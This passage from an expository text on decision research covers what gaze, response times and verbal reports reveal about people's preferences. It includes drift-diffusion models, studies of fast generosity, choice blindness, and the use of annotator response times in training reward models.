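One shopper looks at A for 0.8 seconds, which brings the evidence to 2.0. A glance at B for 0.2 seconds lowers it to 1.24. Another 0.7 seconds looking at A brings it to +3, and the shopper takes A. A second shopper with the same values looks at A for only 0.4 seconds, which brings the evidence to 1.0, and then looks at B. About 1.05 seconds later, the evidence reaches −3 and this shopper takes B.

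Both shoppers value B more, but an observer who saw only their choices would conclude that the first shopper preferred A. With these numbers, the evidence moves towards A on average whenever a shopper looks at A more than about 60% of the time.

### Experiments that try to shift choices through gaze

To find out whether gaze has this effect, researchers have to change where people look, or at least when they choose, for reasons unrelated to their preferences. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) changed when people chose. Participants considered two answers to a moral question while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The computer had secretly picked one answer at random as the target. Once the participant had looked at the target for long enough, the computer interrupted to ask for a decision.

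The Psychologist reports that in a first experiment, which had no preselected target, researchers interrupted people after they had looked at one answer for at least 750 milliseconds and the other for at least 250. People chose the answer they had looked at longer 59.6% of the time. In similar work from 2013, Pärnamets and colleagues report that people chose a randomly preselected answer about 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Participants did not notice that their eye movements had determined when they were interrupted.

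The experiment shows that the timing of an interruption can change a moral choice, but not that looking changed anyone's preference. Someone wavering between two answers may look at whichever one they are leaning towards. If so, when the computer interrupts them while they are looking at the target, they will tend to be leaning towards it, even if looking has no effect on their preference.

*The Power of Attention* describes a similar experiment with 116 people, who also tended to choose the target. The researchers concluded that selection effects limited what they could infer from this. In a preregistered follow-up with 100 people, the researchers presented the alternatives one after another, which gave them more control over what people saw and when.

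Glaholt and Reingold (2011), in *Eye Movement Monitoring as a Process Tracing Methodology in Decision Making Research*, also controlled what people could see, using a display that responded to their gaze. They tested the gaze cascade model, in which looking at an option increases liking for it, which leads to more looking, until the person chooses. The results did not match the model's predictions, and they concluded that eye movements reflect how people screen and evaluate the options. This counts against the model's feedback loop, but gaze could still have a smaller effect.

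Researchers can also influence gaze by moving the options around the screen, as Reutskaja and colleagues did in their snack experiment. Lugrin and colleagues varied where the payoffs appeared in their Prisoner's Dilemma table. People cooperated in 25% of rounds when the row for the partner's cooperation was at the bottom and in 22% when it was at the top. The 88 partners, who played the same games in a brain scanner, showed a similar effect.

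Longer looks cannot explain this effect. People looked at the cooperation row longer when it was at the top, and longer looks at that row generally went with more cooperation, so moving it to the top should have made people cooperate more. Lugrin and colleagues suggest that the order of looks mattered, though their analysis was exploratory. The experiment is good evidence that layout affects cooperation, but weaker evidence about how it does so.

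Some displays change choices by showing people information they would not have looked up. In a study by Civai, Capraro and Polonio of how people respond to injustice, people who preferred to look at the offender's payoff changed their behaviour when the researchers showed them the victim's payoff instead. They may have cared about victims all along and not thought to check the victim's payoff. In the attentional drift-diffusion model, by contrast, someone can know both values and still give less weight to the one they are not looking at.

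### Inferring a goal when gaze affects the choice

If looking affects choosing, researchers can use gaze to correct an inference from choices. In the example with two snacks, a researcher who knew θ would treat the first shopper's choice of A as weak evidence of a preference for A, because the shopper had looked at A most of the time. But this correction assumes that the shopper's gaze did not follow a growing preference. If shoppers look at A because they are already leaning towards it, the correction will underestimate how much they like it.

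Changing where information appears helps separate these cases. A person who looks at their partner's payoffs wherever they appear probably finds them relevant, while a person who always starts at the top left may just have a reading habit. In Lugrin and colleagues' experiment, 68% of first looks went to the top row. But each payoff's position varied across rounds, so such habits cannot easily explain why some people spent more time overall than others looking at their partner's payoffs. Those people may still have looked for strategic reasons, as the senders who told bigger lies did.

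Lugrin and colleagues also estimated their model separately for each layout. People's choices changed between layouts, but the estimated weight they gave to their partner's payoff did not change significantly. The estimate of how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate did change, even though moving a row down the screen gives people no reason to expect a more cooperative partner. The model had no term for attention, so an effect of attention may have appeared as a change in beliefs. In a model without beliefs, the same change in behaviour might have looked like a change in how much people cared about their partners.

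## Response times and strength of preference

Two shoppers with the same values may choose differently because they happen to look at different snacks, and one shopper may choose differently from day to day. People often change their answers when experimenters offer them the same pair of options repeatedly. Economists usually describe this with a random utility model, in which the value of each option varies around an average and the person takes whichever is worth more at that moment. The averages represent the person's preferences. Economists call the variation noise, whether it comes from changing tastes, misjudging the options or differences between the people in a data set.

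Researchers can infer preferences from choice frequencies if they know how the noise in those choices is distributed, as Magnac and Thesmar assumed. But nobody can observe the noise directly, and a wrong assumption about its distribution can reverse the inferred preference. Response times provide some information about the noise if people decide faster when they value one option much more than the other.

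### Choosing an option more often without preferring it

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between phones x and y, and let D be how much more x is worth to them than y at the moment of choice. D is +1 on 60% of occasions and −2 on the other 40%, so they choose x 60% of the time. But the average of D is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, so y is worth more to them on average.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reports that specialists have long known that choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options unless researchers restrict the noise. Researchers usually assume that the noise is symmetric, meaning that D is as likely to be a given amount above its average as the same amount below it. If so, the option someone chooses more than half the time must be the one they prefer.

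Symmetry can fail in ordinary cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues imagine a person choosing between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person's appetite for risk varies evenly over a range, and they take the certain payment 60% of the time. The gamble still has the higher average utility, by about 0.05, because when the person prefers the gamble, they prefer it strongly. A researcher who assumed symmetry would conclude that the person prefers the certain payment. Similar assumptions have affected real research. In 2000, Buschena and Zilberman found that one set of choices between gambles supported alternatives to expected utility theory if the noise was assumed to be equally large in every choice, but not if its size could vary.

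These examples treat the option with the higher average utility as the preferred one. Someone might instead say that a person who wants x on most days prefers x, no matter how strongly they want y on the other days. Response times cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what counts as a preference.

### A condition on response times

Psychologists have found in many tasks that people answer faster when the options differ more. The pattern appears even when people say which of two numbers is larger, and a study from 1937 found it in choices between colours. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add it to the random utility model by assuming that response time depends only on the size of D at the moment of choice. They assume that a larger difference always produces a faster answer, but make no assumption about how much faster.

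Let p be the probability that the person chooses x. Let F(x)(t) be the share of their choices of x that they make within t seconds, and F(y)(t) the same share for y. The theorem is that x has at least as high an average utility as y if

F(y)(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F(x)(t) for all t ≥ 0.

If the left side is also strictly smaller at some t, the person strictly prefers x. After multiplying both sides by 1 − p, the condition is simply that the person has chosen x at least as often as y by every deadline.

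The proof works because the fastest choices come from the largest differences. The choices a person makes before a given deadline are the ones in which D was larger than some size v in either direction. If x is level or ahead at every deadline, then for every v, D is at least as likely to be above v as below −v. The average of D equals

∫ [P(D ≥ v) − P(D ≤ −v)] dv, with the integral running from 0 upwards,

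and this cannot be negative if the expression in brackets never is.

In the phone example, suppose that a difference of size 1 takes two seconds to resolve and a difference of size 2 takes one second. After one second, the person has chosen y on 40% of occasions and has not yet chosen x on any. F(y)(1) is 1 and F(x)(1) is 0, so the condition would require 1 ≤ 1.5 × 0, which is false. A researcher who used the theorem would therefore not conclude from the 60% that the person prefers x. (Strictly, the theorem covers noise without gaps between its possible values, but spreading the two values out a little would not change the result.)

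The researcher also could not conclude that the person prefers y, because x is ahead by the end of two seconds. This caution is appropriate because, although the times show that the choices of y came from larger differences than the choices of x, they don't show how much larger. If the choices of y had come from differences of −1.1 instead of −2, the average of D would have been +0.16.

The condition is less demanding than it may look. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it detects every preference correctly in data generated by any model with symmetric noise, including the logit and probit models that economists use most. This also holds for most such models when the recorded times contain additional random error. A researcher who assumes one of these models can therefore use the condition without missing any preference, and avoids a mistake if the assumption is wrong.

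The theorem replaces an assumption about noise with one about response times, and data on a single pair of options cannot test the new assumption. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their model can fit any combination of choice frequencies and response times for one pair. Someone who quickly presses the left-hand button out of habit would therefore seem to prefer whatever is on the left. With three or more options, data can contradict the assumption, because the response times might imply that a person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Experimenters can also detect the habit by swapping the sides on which the options appear.

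### Options that a person never compared

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal a preference between two options that the person never chose between. Suppose someone chooses phone z over phone x in 80 of 100 choices, and z over phone y in 60 of 100. These frequencies alone don't show that y is closer to z in value, and therefore better than x, because the comparison between z and y may have been noisier.

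To measure how far z is ahead of x, the researcher counts the 20 choices of x and finds the 20th fastest of the 80 choices of z. Because the noise is symmetric, D rises above twice its average as often as it falls below zero. It must have done so in about 20 choices, and these were the fastest choices of z. The 20th fastest time is therefore how long the person takes to choose when D is twice its average. For z and y, the corresponding time is the 40th fastest of 60. If the first time is 2.5 seconds and the second is 1.5 seconds, z is further ahead of y than of x, so the person prefers x to y. Comparing average response times would not be a reliable substitute.

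If the noise also has exactly the same shape for every pair, researchers can predict how often the person would choose x over y. Because these predictions are easy to check, they test the assumptions better than the original choices do. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer added an application to data in the 2021 published version of their paper and reported that the predictions were remarkably accurate.

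### The drift-diffusion model

The theorem assumes very little about how people decide. The drift-diffusion model is more specific, which makes it possible to estimate the strength of a preference numerically. In its basic form, evidence builds up at an average rate μ, called the drift, which is the same wherever the person looks, and σ is the size of the random changes around it. The evidence starts at zero, and the person chooses x if it reaches B first and y if it reaches −B first. A positive drift means the person prefers x, and a larger drift means a stronger preference.

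With fixed boundaries, the standard formulas are:

Probability of choosing x = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μB/σ²))

Mean decision time = (B/μ) × tanh(μB/σ²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. If the drift is zero, the mean time is B²/σ².

Let σ be 1 and B be 1.5. Someone who is indifferent chooses x half the time and takes 2.25 seconds on average. With a drift of 0.5, the person chooses x 82% of the time and takes 1.9 seconds. With a drift of 1, the figures are 95% and 1.4 seconds.

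A more cautious person, whose boundaries are twice as far apart and whose drift is only 0.25, also chooses x 82% of the time, like the person with a drift of 0.5, because the greater caution offsets the weaker preference. But the more cautious person takes 7.6 seconds, so response times distinguish the two people if both have the same amount of noise.

Recorded times also include reading the options and pressing a button. If that took two seconds, the first person's recorded average would be 3.9 seconds instead of 1.9, and a researcher who ignored the extra time would underestimate the drift. According to *Time Will Tell*, separating decision time from reading time is a challenge for research outside the laboratory.

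Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, propose a way to estimate preferences from choices and times together. They record a choice of x as z = 1 and a choice of y as z = −1, and call the response time t. They then look for the function g of the two options that minimises the average of

(t/2) × g² − z × g.

For a single pair of options, the best g is the average of z divided by the average of t. Someone who chooses x eight times out of ten and takes two seconds on average has a g of 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. In the drift-diffusion model, this ratio equals μ/B, so if a person is equally cautious across pairs, it is proportional to the strength of their preference in each pair. In the earlier example, the ratio is 1/3 for the first person and 1/12 for the cautious one. The first person's ratio is four times as large, although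 their drift is only twice as large, so comparing people also requires an estimate of their caution.

Echenique and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people chose between smaller payments soon and larger payments later. They fitted a model to 100 choices by each person and used it to predict another 40. On average it got 6% of the choices wrong, fewer than a model fitted without response times. Its estimates of people's patience were also higher than those based on choices alone.

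The researchers consider these estimates more credible because the model predicts better. Better prediction is some evidence for the estimates when the rival models have almost the same structure, as they do here. But a model can predict choices better without estimating the goal better, as in Shah and colleagues' maze experiments.

### Response times in training AI models

Developers of AI models also need to know how strong people's preferences are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators say which of two answers is better, and a reward model learns from these judgements to score new answers. The standard method uses only which answer the annotator preferred. Annotators usually see each pair once, so developers can't estimate the strength of a preference from how often each answer is chosen.

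Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to infer strength of preference from other records, including response times. Their method sorts each annotator's judgements from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of two answers when the judgement was faster. It sorts each annotator's judgements separately so that a generally quick worker does not appear to have stronger preferences. It uses only the order of the times, so it does not depend on the exact relationship between response time and strength of preference.

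With simulated annotators, the method needed only 61–83% as much data as the standard one to perform equally well. But the researchers had programmed these annotators to answer faster when their preferences were stronger. The simulations therefore test whether the method can use this relationship, not whether real annotators show it.

Kaufmann and colleagues then used a data set in which 227 real crowdworkers judged pairs of answers, with four workers judging each pair. The version based on response times performed poorly. Ranking the pairs by how much the four annotators agreed worked much better, and raised the score on a separate test of reward models by 3.0 percentage points over the standard method. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

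The researchers suggest that the times were uninformative because, for each pair, the annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge the answers in several categories and give reasons. A long time might therefore mean that someone had a lot to write about an easy decision. Times from a simpler task might still be useful, but the assumption that worked in the simulations failed on the one set of real response times the researchers tried.

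### Fast generosity

Reverse inference is reasoning from a measurement, such as a short response time, to a mental process that could have caused it. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak made an influential reverse inference about generosity. They used public-goods games, in which each of four people receives 40 units of money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters double the fund and divide it equally, so each unit a person contributes returns half a unit to every member of the group. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each person earns most by contributing nothing. People who decided quickly contributed more, and the researchers concluded that people's intuitive response is to be generous and that calculation makes them more selfish.

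Even if generosity is intuitive, it need not come from a generous goal. Rand and colleagues later proposed that people are quick to cooperate because cooperating usually benefits them in everyday life, where others can return a favour. Someone who cares only about their own earnings could acquire that habit too.

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argued that a fast choice is not necessarily intuitive, because easy choices are fast whatever process produces them. An experimenter who wants to know whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon might offer fine ales alongside cheap bourbons. Many people will strongly prefer the ale, so they will choose it quickly. Another experimenter who offers cheap ales and fine bourbons will find that people choose bourbon quickly instead.

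They first showed the problem with 25 people who each made 70 choices about dividing money with someone else. People chose the selfish option 64% of the time. They took 2.8 seconds on average to choose it and 3.1 seconds to choose the generous one, which might suggest that selfishness is intuitive. But the more often someone chose the selfish option, the faster their selfish choices were compared with their generous ones, with a correlation of 0.6. People who chose each option about equally often made both kinds of choice at almost the same speed. The difference also disappeared when the researchers compared choices in which the chosen option was better by the same amount.

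To make that comparison, they had to estimate from the same choices how much each person cared about the other's money. If an intuitive pull towards selfishness had influenced those choices, it would have been counted as a preference in the estimates, and the comparison could have failed to reveal it. Their next experiment avoids this problem by changing how much it costs to be generous.

Krajbich and colleagues had 175 people play the public-goods game three times, with different returns from the fund. For each return, the table splits people into a faster and a slower half.

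| Return to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Faster people contributed less than slower people when contributing was expensive and more when it was cheap. The difference at the original return of 0.5 could be due to chance. If fast decisions came from an intuitive process that favoured generosity, faster people should have contributed more at every return. The researchers acknowledge that the results do not rule out a general inclination to be generous, but a simple comparison of fast and slow people will not detect it.

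Rand reached a similar conclusion about response times in a later paper with Evans and Dillon, *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (2015), which reports seven studies of the conflict people feel between helping others and helping themselves. People who gave intermediate amounts took longer than both the very selfish and the very generous. This explains why some earlier studies had found that faster people gave more and others that they gave less. If most contributions in a study range from nothing to half, slower people will give more, but if most range from half to everything, they will give less. When the researchers increased the conflict, people took longer and made more intermediate decisions.

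### Fast mistakes

A quick contribution may also be an error. In the ordinary public-goods game, the best choice for a selfish person is to contribute nothing, so any mistake looks like generosity. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2014), in *Error Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed games in which some contributions could be neither selfish nor generous. Each person in a group of four had $10. In one version a person earned most by contributing $3, and in the other by contributing $7. In both versions, the group earned most if everyone contributed $9. Anyone who gave less than $3 in the first version, or less than $7 in the second, reduced their own earnings and everyone else's.

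In the main experiment, 160 students chose at their own pace. In a second experiment with slightly different payoffs, another 160 either had to decide within 35 seconds or had to wait at least that long. The average contributions were:

| | $3 earns the person most | $7 earns the person most |
|---|---|---|
| Faster half, own pace | $5.54 | $6.08 |
| Slower half, own pace | $4.56 | $7.05 |
| Time limit | $5.85 | $5.55 |
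| Forced delay | $5.43 | $7.38 |

Faster people gave more than slower people in the first version, as in Rand and colleagues' experiment, but less in the second. Slower people's contributions depended strongly on the version, while faster people gave about the same in both. Of the 33 people in the main experiment whose contributions reduced everyone's earnings, 72% had decided in less than the median time of 41.5 seconds.

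A spiteful person might accept a loss to hurt the others, so these contributions are not mistakes for every goal. But across several versions of the experiment, mistakes became much rarer with practice, falling from 30% of first decisions to 8.5% of decisions in the last of ten further rounds. Learning how the payoffs worked would explain this decline, whereas there is no obvious reason why spite would fade so quickly.

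Recalde and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Krajbich and colleagues, whose faster participants raised their contributions from 14% to 70% as the return from the fund increased, while slower participants raised theirs only from 38% to 58%. A likely reason is that the decisions required different amounts of reading. Krajbich and colleagues described each return briefly, had everyone decide at all three returns, and excluded 29 people who failed questions about the game. Recalde and colleagues' participants had to work out their incentives from a large table of payoffs, and each saw only one version before making the decision analyzed here. A fast answer in Krajbich and colleagues' experiment often came from a strong preference, whereas in Recalde and colleagues' it may have come from someone who had not finished reading. A record of which payoffs people looked at would help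 to distinguish these cases.

### How fast is intuitive?

Many of the decisions that researchers have called intuitive took a long time. In *Fairness is intuitive*, a commentary on an experiment of the same name, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) point out that fair decisions in the experiment took 38.4 seconds on average, compared with 48.5 for selfish ones. These times included reading the instructions, but both groups had ample time to think. Both might have done so, with the selfish group taking a little longer, or some people might have changed their minds twice.

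Myrseth and Wollbrant also reanalysed Rand and colleagues' data. Among decisions made within four seconds, slower people seemed to cooperate more, and the opposite pattern appeared only among decisions that took longer. If the fastest decisions are the most likely to be intuitive, this fits poorly with the claim that intuition favours cooperation.

These criticisms do not apply to every use of response times to study intuition. In *Rethinking fast and slow* (2016), Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues reply that Krajbich and colleagues addressed only theories that label one response intuitive and the other deliberate. In other theories with two kinds of thinking, people deliberate when they notice a conflict between two possible answers, and deliberation can lead to either one.

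In one example problem, Paul belongs to a group that is 99.5% nurses, but his description sounds more like a doctor. In an experiment with problems of this kind, people who answered from the stereotype took about five seconds longer when the group's composition favored a different answer than when it favored the same one. The researchers controlled whether the stereotype and the composition conflicted, and they compared how long people took to give the same answer to different versions of a problem, rather than different answers to the same version.

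Pennycook and colleagues accept that a single-process model could also explain this slowing, but they put more weight on a second finding. When they made the group's composition less one-sided, such as 70% instead of 99.5%, the extra time for stereotypical answers shrank, but the time for answers based on the composition did not change. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, both answers take the same time on average, so changing the drift should affect both. This is evidence against that simple model, but a more complicated single-process model might still fit. The finding also concerns how people reason about probabilities, and does not support the inference that fast contributions show generous intuitions.

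### Making people decide quickly

Experimenters can change how people decide instead of comparing people who happen to be fast or slow. In the last two of their seven studies, Evans and colleagues encouraged some people to rely on intuition. These people cooperated more, although they felt no less conflicted and their decisions were no more extreme. Rand therefore still had evidence that intuition favours cooperation, but it came from changing how people decided rather than from response times.

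Tests with time limits have had mixed results. Rand and colleagues found in 2012 and 2014 that people who had to decide quickly contributed more than people who had to wait. Recalde and colleagues report that later tests by Tinghög and colleagues in 2013 and Bouwmeester and colleagues in 2017 largely failed to reproduce this. Recalde and colleagues also point out that if people who miss the deadline tend to be selfish, excluding them will make the remaining group look more generous even if the time limit changed nobody's decision. In their own test, five of the 80 people with a time limit missed it, and including or excluding them did not change the conclusions.

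A time limit may not make people rely on intuition at all. Myrseth and Wollbrant note that the median response times under pressure in Rand and colleagues' studies were between 6 and 13 seconds, which leaves time for some deliberation. A limit can also change choices by making people less careful. In the drift-diffusion model, someone in a hurry has boundaries that are closer together, so they decide on less evidence. A person who prefers the selfish option with a drift of 0.5 and normally has boundaries at 1.5 and −1.5 chooses the generous option 18% of the time. If a time limit halves the distance to the boundaries, they choose it 32% of the time, even though their preference hasn't changed. For someone who prefers the generous option by the same amount, the same limit would reduce generous choices from 82% to 68%.

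## Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

A person who contributes to a common fund within four seconds may be generous or careless, or may not have finished reading the instructions. The response time doesn't show which, but the person may be able to say. In a verbal report, unlike in a search log, a gaze record or a response time, people can state a goal directly, as when a shopper says "I need to save money". Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues note that people can report their goals and plans, the strategies they are consciously applying and the emotions they feel.

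Anyone who relies on a person's report of their goal has to assume that the person knows the goal and is honest about it. Psychologists disagree about how much people know about their own decisions, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in when people speak and what they are asked.

### What people can put into words

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, based their account on a simple theory of memory. People briefly hold the few things they attend to in short-term memory and can report them directly while they are there. Some of this information passes into long-term memory, and people may later recover it or mistakenly recover something similar. They cannot report anything that never reached short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report getting 315 on the way to 765, but someone who adds 3 and 4 has no intermediate step to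 report. Practice also removes steps from short-term memory, so people can say less about things they do often.

The theory implies that some reports deserve more trust than others. People who think in words can speak their thoughts with almost no extra effort. People who think in images have to put them into words, which may slow them down but should not change what they think about next. Asking people to explain their reasons as they go can change the decision, because they must attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. If they are asked for reasons later, they may work out a plausible answer instead of remembering one. But Ericsson and Simon accept reports made immediately after a short task, provided that the researcher asks what people remember thinking during it and not how they generally do such tasks.

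Suppose a customer buys the cheapest of six phones, and says this while choosing:

> Two-forty … one-ninety … three hundred, no. One-sixty. Camera, twelve megapixels, is that … doesn't matter. Rent's due Friday. Anything under one-sixty? No. One-sixty, then.

Ten minutes later, a researcher asks why the customer chose that phone, and the customer replies:

> I wanted good value. I don't take many photos, so there was no point paying for a better camera. I always compare everything before I buy.

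By Ericsson and Simon's account, the first transcript is the better evidence. It contains prices in the order the customer read them, which a search log could confirm. The second contains a false claim about comparing everything and a remark about photos that may be true but did not come up during the choice. However, the customer states a goal only in the second. A reader of the first has to connect the rent with the search for a lower price to find a goal, which is also an inference.

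People can state a goal while thinking aloud if they are attending to it. Ericsson and Simon consider such a statement better evidence the less the researcher has prompted it. They compare three ways of learning that someone had a particular subgoal while solving a problem. The weakest is to ask whether they had it, because anyone could say yes. It is better if the person names the subgoal when asked whether they had any subgoals, and better still if they mention it unprompted while describing what they did.

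A person's silence about a goal is much weaker evidence than their mention of it. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a transcript is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If practice makes thoughts harder to report, someone who has saved money for years may be less likely to mention saving as a goal than someone who started last week.

Ericsson and Simon also cite evidence that people act on what they say. In one card-sorting experiment, people stated their rules as they sorted and broke them in only 11 of 34,408 trials. This agreement is impressive, but someone who has just announced a rule has a reason to stick to it.

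### The case against self-knowledge

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one experiment, 52 people in a shop took part in what they thought was a consumer survey. They looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that the participants were following a shopper's habit of looking at everything before settling on something.

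Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some may have been afraid of looking silly. But they think people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible, and most people think a stocking's knit or sheerness is a good reason to prefer it and its place on a table is not.

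If so, an outsider who knows nothing about a person's thoughts should be able to guess the explanation that person will give. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant. They varied five facts between files, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The women rated the applicant in four ways and then said how each fact had affected each rating. A separate group, who had not seen any file, guessed how such facts would affect their ratings. The correlations were:

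| Rating | Readers' explanations and outsiders' guesses | Readers' explanations and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers and the outsiders were both right about the intelligence rating. On the other three ratings, the readers' explanations had little to do with what had actually affected them, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. Each correlation covers only five facts, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, the close agreement between the two groups would be hard to explain if the readers had been consulting memories that the outsiders did not have.

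Ericsson and Simon replied that these experiments did not ask for the kind of report that should be accurate according to their theory. The questions came after the event, often after a delay, and many could not have been answered from memory. A woman who read that the applicant had spilled coffee never read the file without that detail, so she could not remember how much it changed her liking for the applicant. Nisbett and Wilson had written that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate. They thought that interrupting people during a decision, or telling them beforehand to watch their own thoughts, might produce better reports.

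The reply is convincing about explanations given afterwards, but thinking aloud would probably not have revealed the effect of position either. If the shoppers never thought about which pair was on the right, they would not have mentioned it while choosing or afterwards. Thinking aloud can show what people considered without showing everything that influenced them.

The stockings experiment also shows less about goals than people sometimes assume. The researchers asked for the best pair, and the shoppers may have known that they were trying to find it, even though they were wrong about why one pair seemed best. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that critics of introspection have confused knowing a decision process with knowing what caused it. Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own evaluations and plans.

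But reports of past preferences can also be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had chosen to do so. Their opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions as their old ones. Someone who explains a purchase afterwards may likewise be describing a preference they acquired by buying the item.

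### Defending a choice one did not make

In the stockings experiment, the researchers could show that position had affected the group but not that any particular shopper had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to identify false reasons given by individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the person the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

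People immediately noticed only 46 of 354 switches, or 13%. Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27%. When they missed a switch, they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Judges who did not know which photographs had been switched found these reasons just as detailed, emotional and confident as reasons for real choices.

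Some of the reasons mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so they could not have been the reasons for the original choice. Others fitted only the chosen face. For example, one person holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had picked her because she smiled. An explanation given afterwards can therefore include real reasons, but a reader who did not know about the switch could not reliably identify them.

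Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. Later experiments raise doubts about how often people miss the switches. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, in which participants pointed out 16.9% of the switches immediately, close to the original figure. But when the researchers asked at the end whether there had been any problems, many people who had said nothing until then mentioned the switches. In total, 75% of participants reported at least one switch.

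Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for signs that people notice switches without reporting them. They had 64 people choose between photographs on a computer, switched eight of 30 choices, and measured participants' pupils for five seconds before asking them to explain each choice. Pupils widened more after switches, whether or not the participant reported them. Participants later also said that they had noticed switches without mentioning them.

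These results make it likely that the earlier experiments overstated how often people were truly unaware of the switches. Grassi and colleagues call them conclusive evidence that people detect switches covertly, which seems too strong. A pupil may widen because something seems odd, before the person knows what it is, and some of the comparisons included as few as 11 people. The participants' later claims to have noticed are also explanations after the event, the kind of report in dispute.

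If people noticed the switch and defended the wrong photograph anyway, they knew their own preferences better than Johansson and colleagues supposed, but their explanations were no more accurate. They may have been reluctant to accuse the experimenter of cheating, or may not have cared which face they had picked. An explanation given out of politeness can mislead us about a person's goals as much as one given out of ignorance.

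People gave all of these explanations after choosing, while looking at the wrong photograph, so the experiments provide little evidence about what they would have reported while still comparing the two faces. Reports made during a choice can also be hard to interpret. In a 1989 study by Henry Montgomery and Ola Svenson, people thought aloud while choosing a home. They gave the option they eventually took more attention and praise than the others well before they settled on it. Some of that praise may have been the reason for the choice, but people may also have been trying to justify an option they already favoured.

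### Whether talking changes the decision

Thinking aloud is useful as evidence about ordinary decisions only if people decide in much the same way when silent. Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud would slow people down a little but change nothing else, as long as nobody asked for explanations. The evidence mostly supports this. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Fox, Ericsson and Best's 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour. But Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) found that thinking aloud could change how accurately people answered.

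Wurgaft and colleagues ran their own test with the Game of 24, where players make 24 from four numbers using only basic arithmetic. They assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to play without being told to speak. On the same problems, people who thought aloud solved 49% and the others solved 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking aloud made people slower, at 125.1 seconds per problem compared with 117.7. It did not noticeably change which problems they found hard. Problem difficulty correlated 0.79 between the two conditions, about the same as the 0.83 between random halves of the people who thought aloud.

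This is reassuring for puzzles, where everyone is trying to find the same right answer. But someone deciding how much to give to a stranger might find it harder to say "I'd rather keep it" into a microphone than to keep the money silently. Thinking aloud could change the choice without interfering with the person's reasoning, and a test of arithmetic would not detect this.

### Rules that people wrote for themselves

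People may also know their own strategies well enough for someone else to apply them. *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation* (Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast, 2008) tested this with mobile phones. In the first experiment, 37 students each selected the features they cared about from 33, and then made 30 imaginary purchases from sets of four phones. Afterwards, an experimenter helped each student turn their strategy into a rule precise enough for a computer to follow. A student who rejected phones that were "too expensive", for example, had to name a price. One student's rule was to reject any phone without text messaging and a vibrating alert, buy the cheapest of the rest and take the smallest if there was a tie.

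The 31 students' usable rules predicted 73% of their choices. Picking at random would have predicted 25%, and other students' rules predicted 34%. The researchers also tried 11 standard strategies on each student's choices, such as adding up weighted scores or comparing phones on the most important feature first. Even the best-fitting strategy for each student predicted only 66%.

In a second experiment, 27 students could also decline all the phones, and their rules predicted 67% of their decisions. Much of the remaining error may come from the students' inconsistency. When they saw the same four phones again, they made the same decision only 73% of the time. Their rules predicted 78% of the decisions they repeated and 40% of those they changed. The rules were about equally accurate whether students read the information through Mouselab or under an eye tracker.

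These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people have no special knowledge of how they choose. But the students' rules matched what they chose better than how they searched. In the first experiment, when students found something that should have ruled out a phone, they stopped reading about it only a third of the time. In the second, students looked at about 50% more information than their rules required, yet missed about 18% of what the rules did require.

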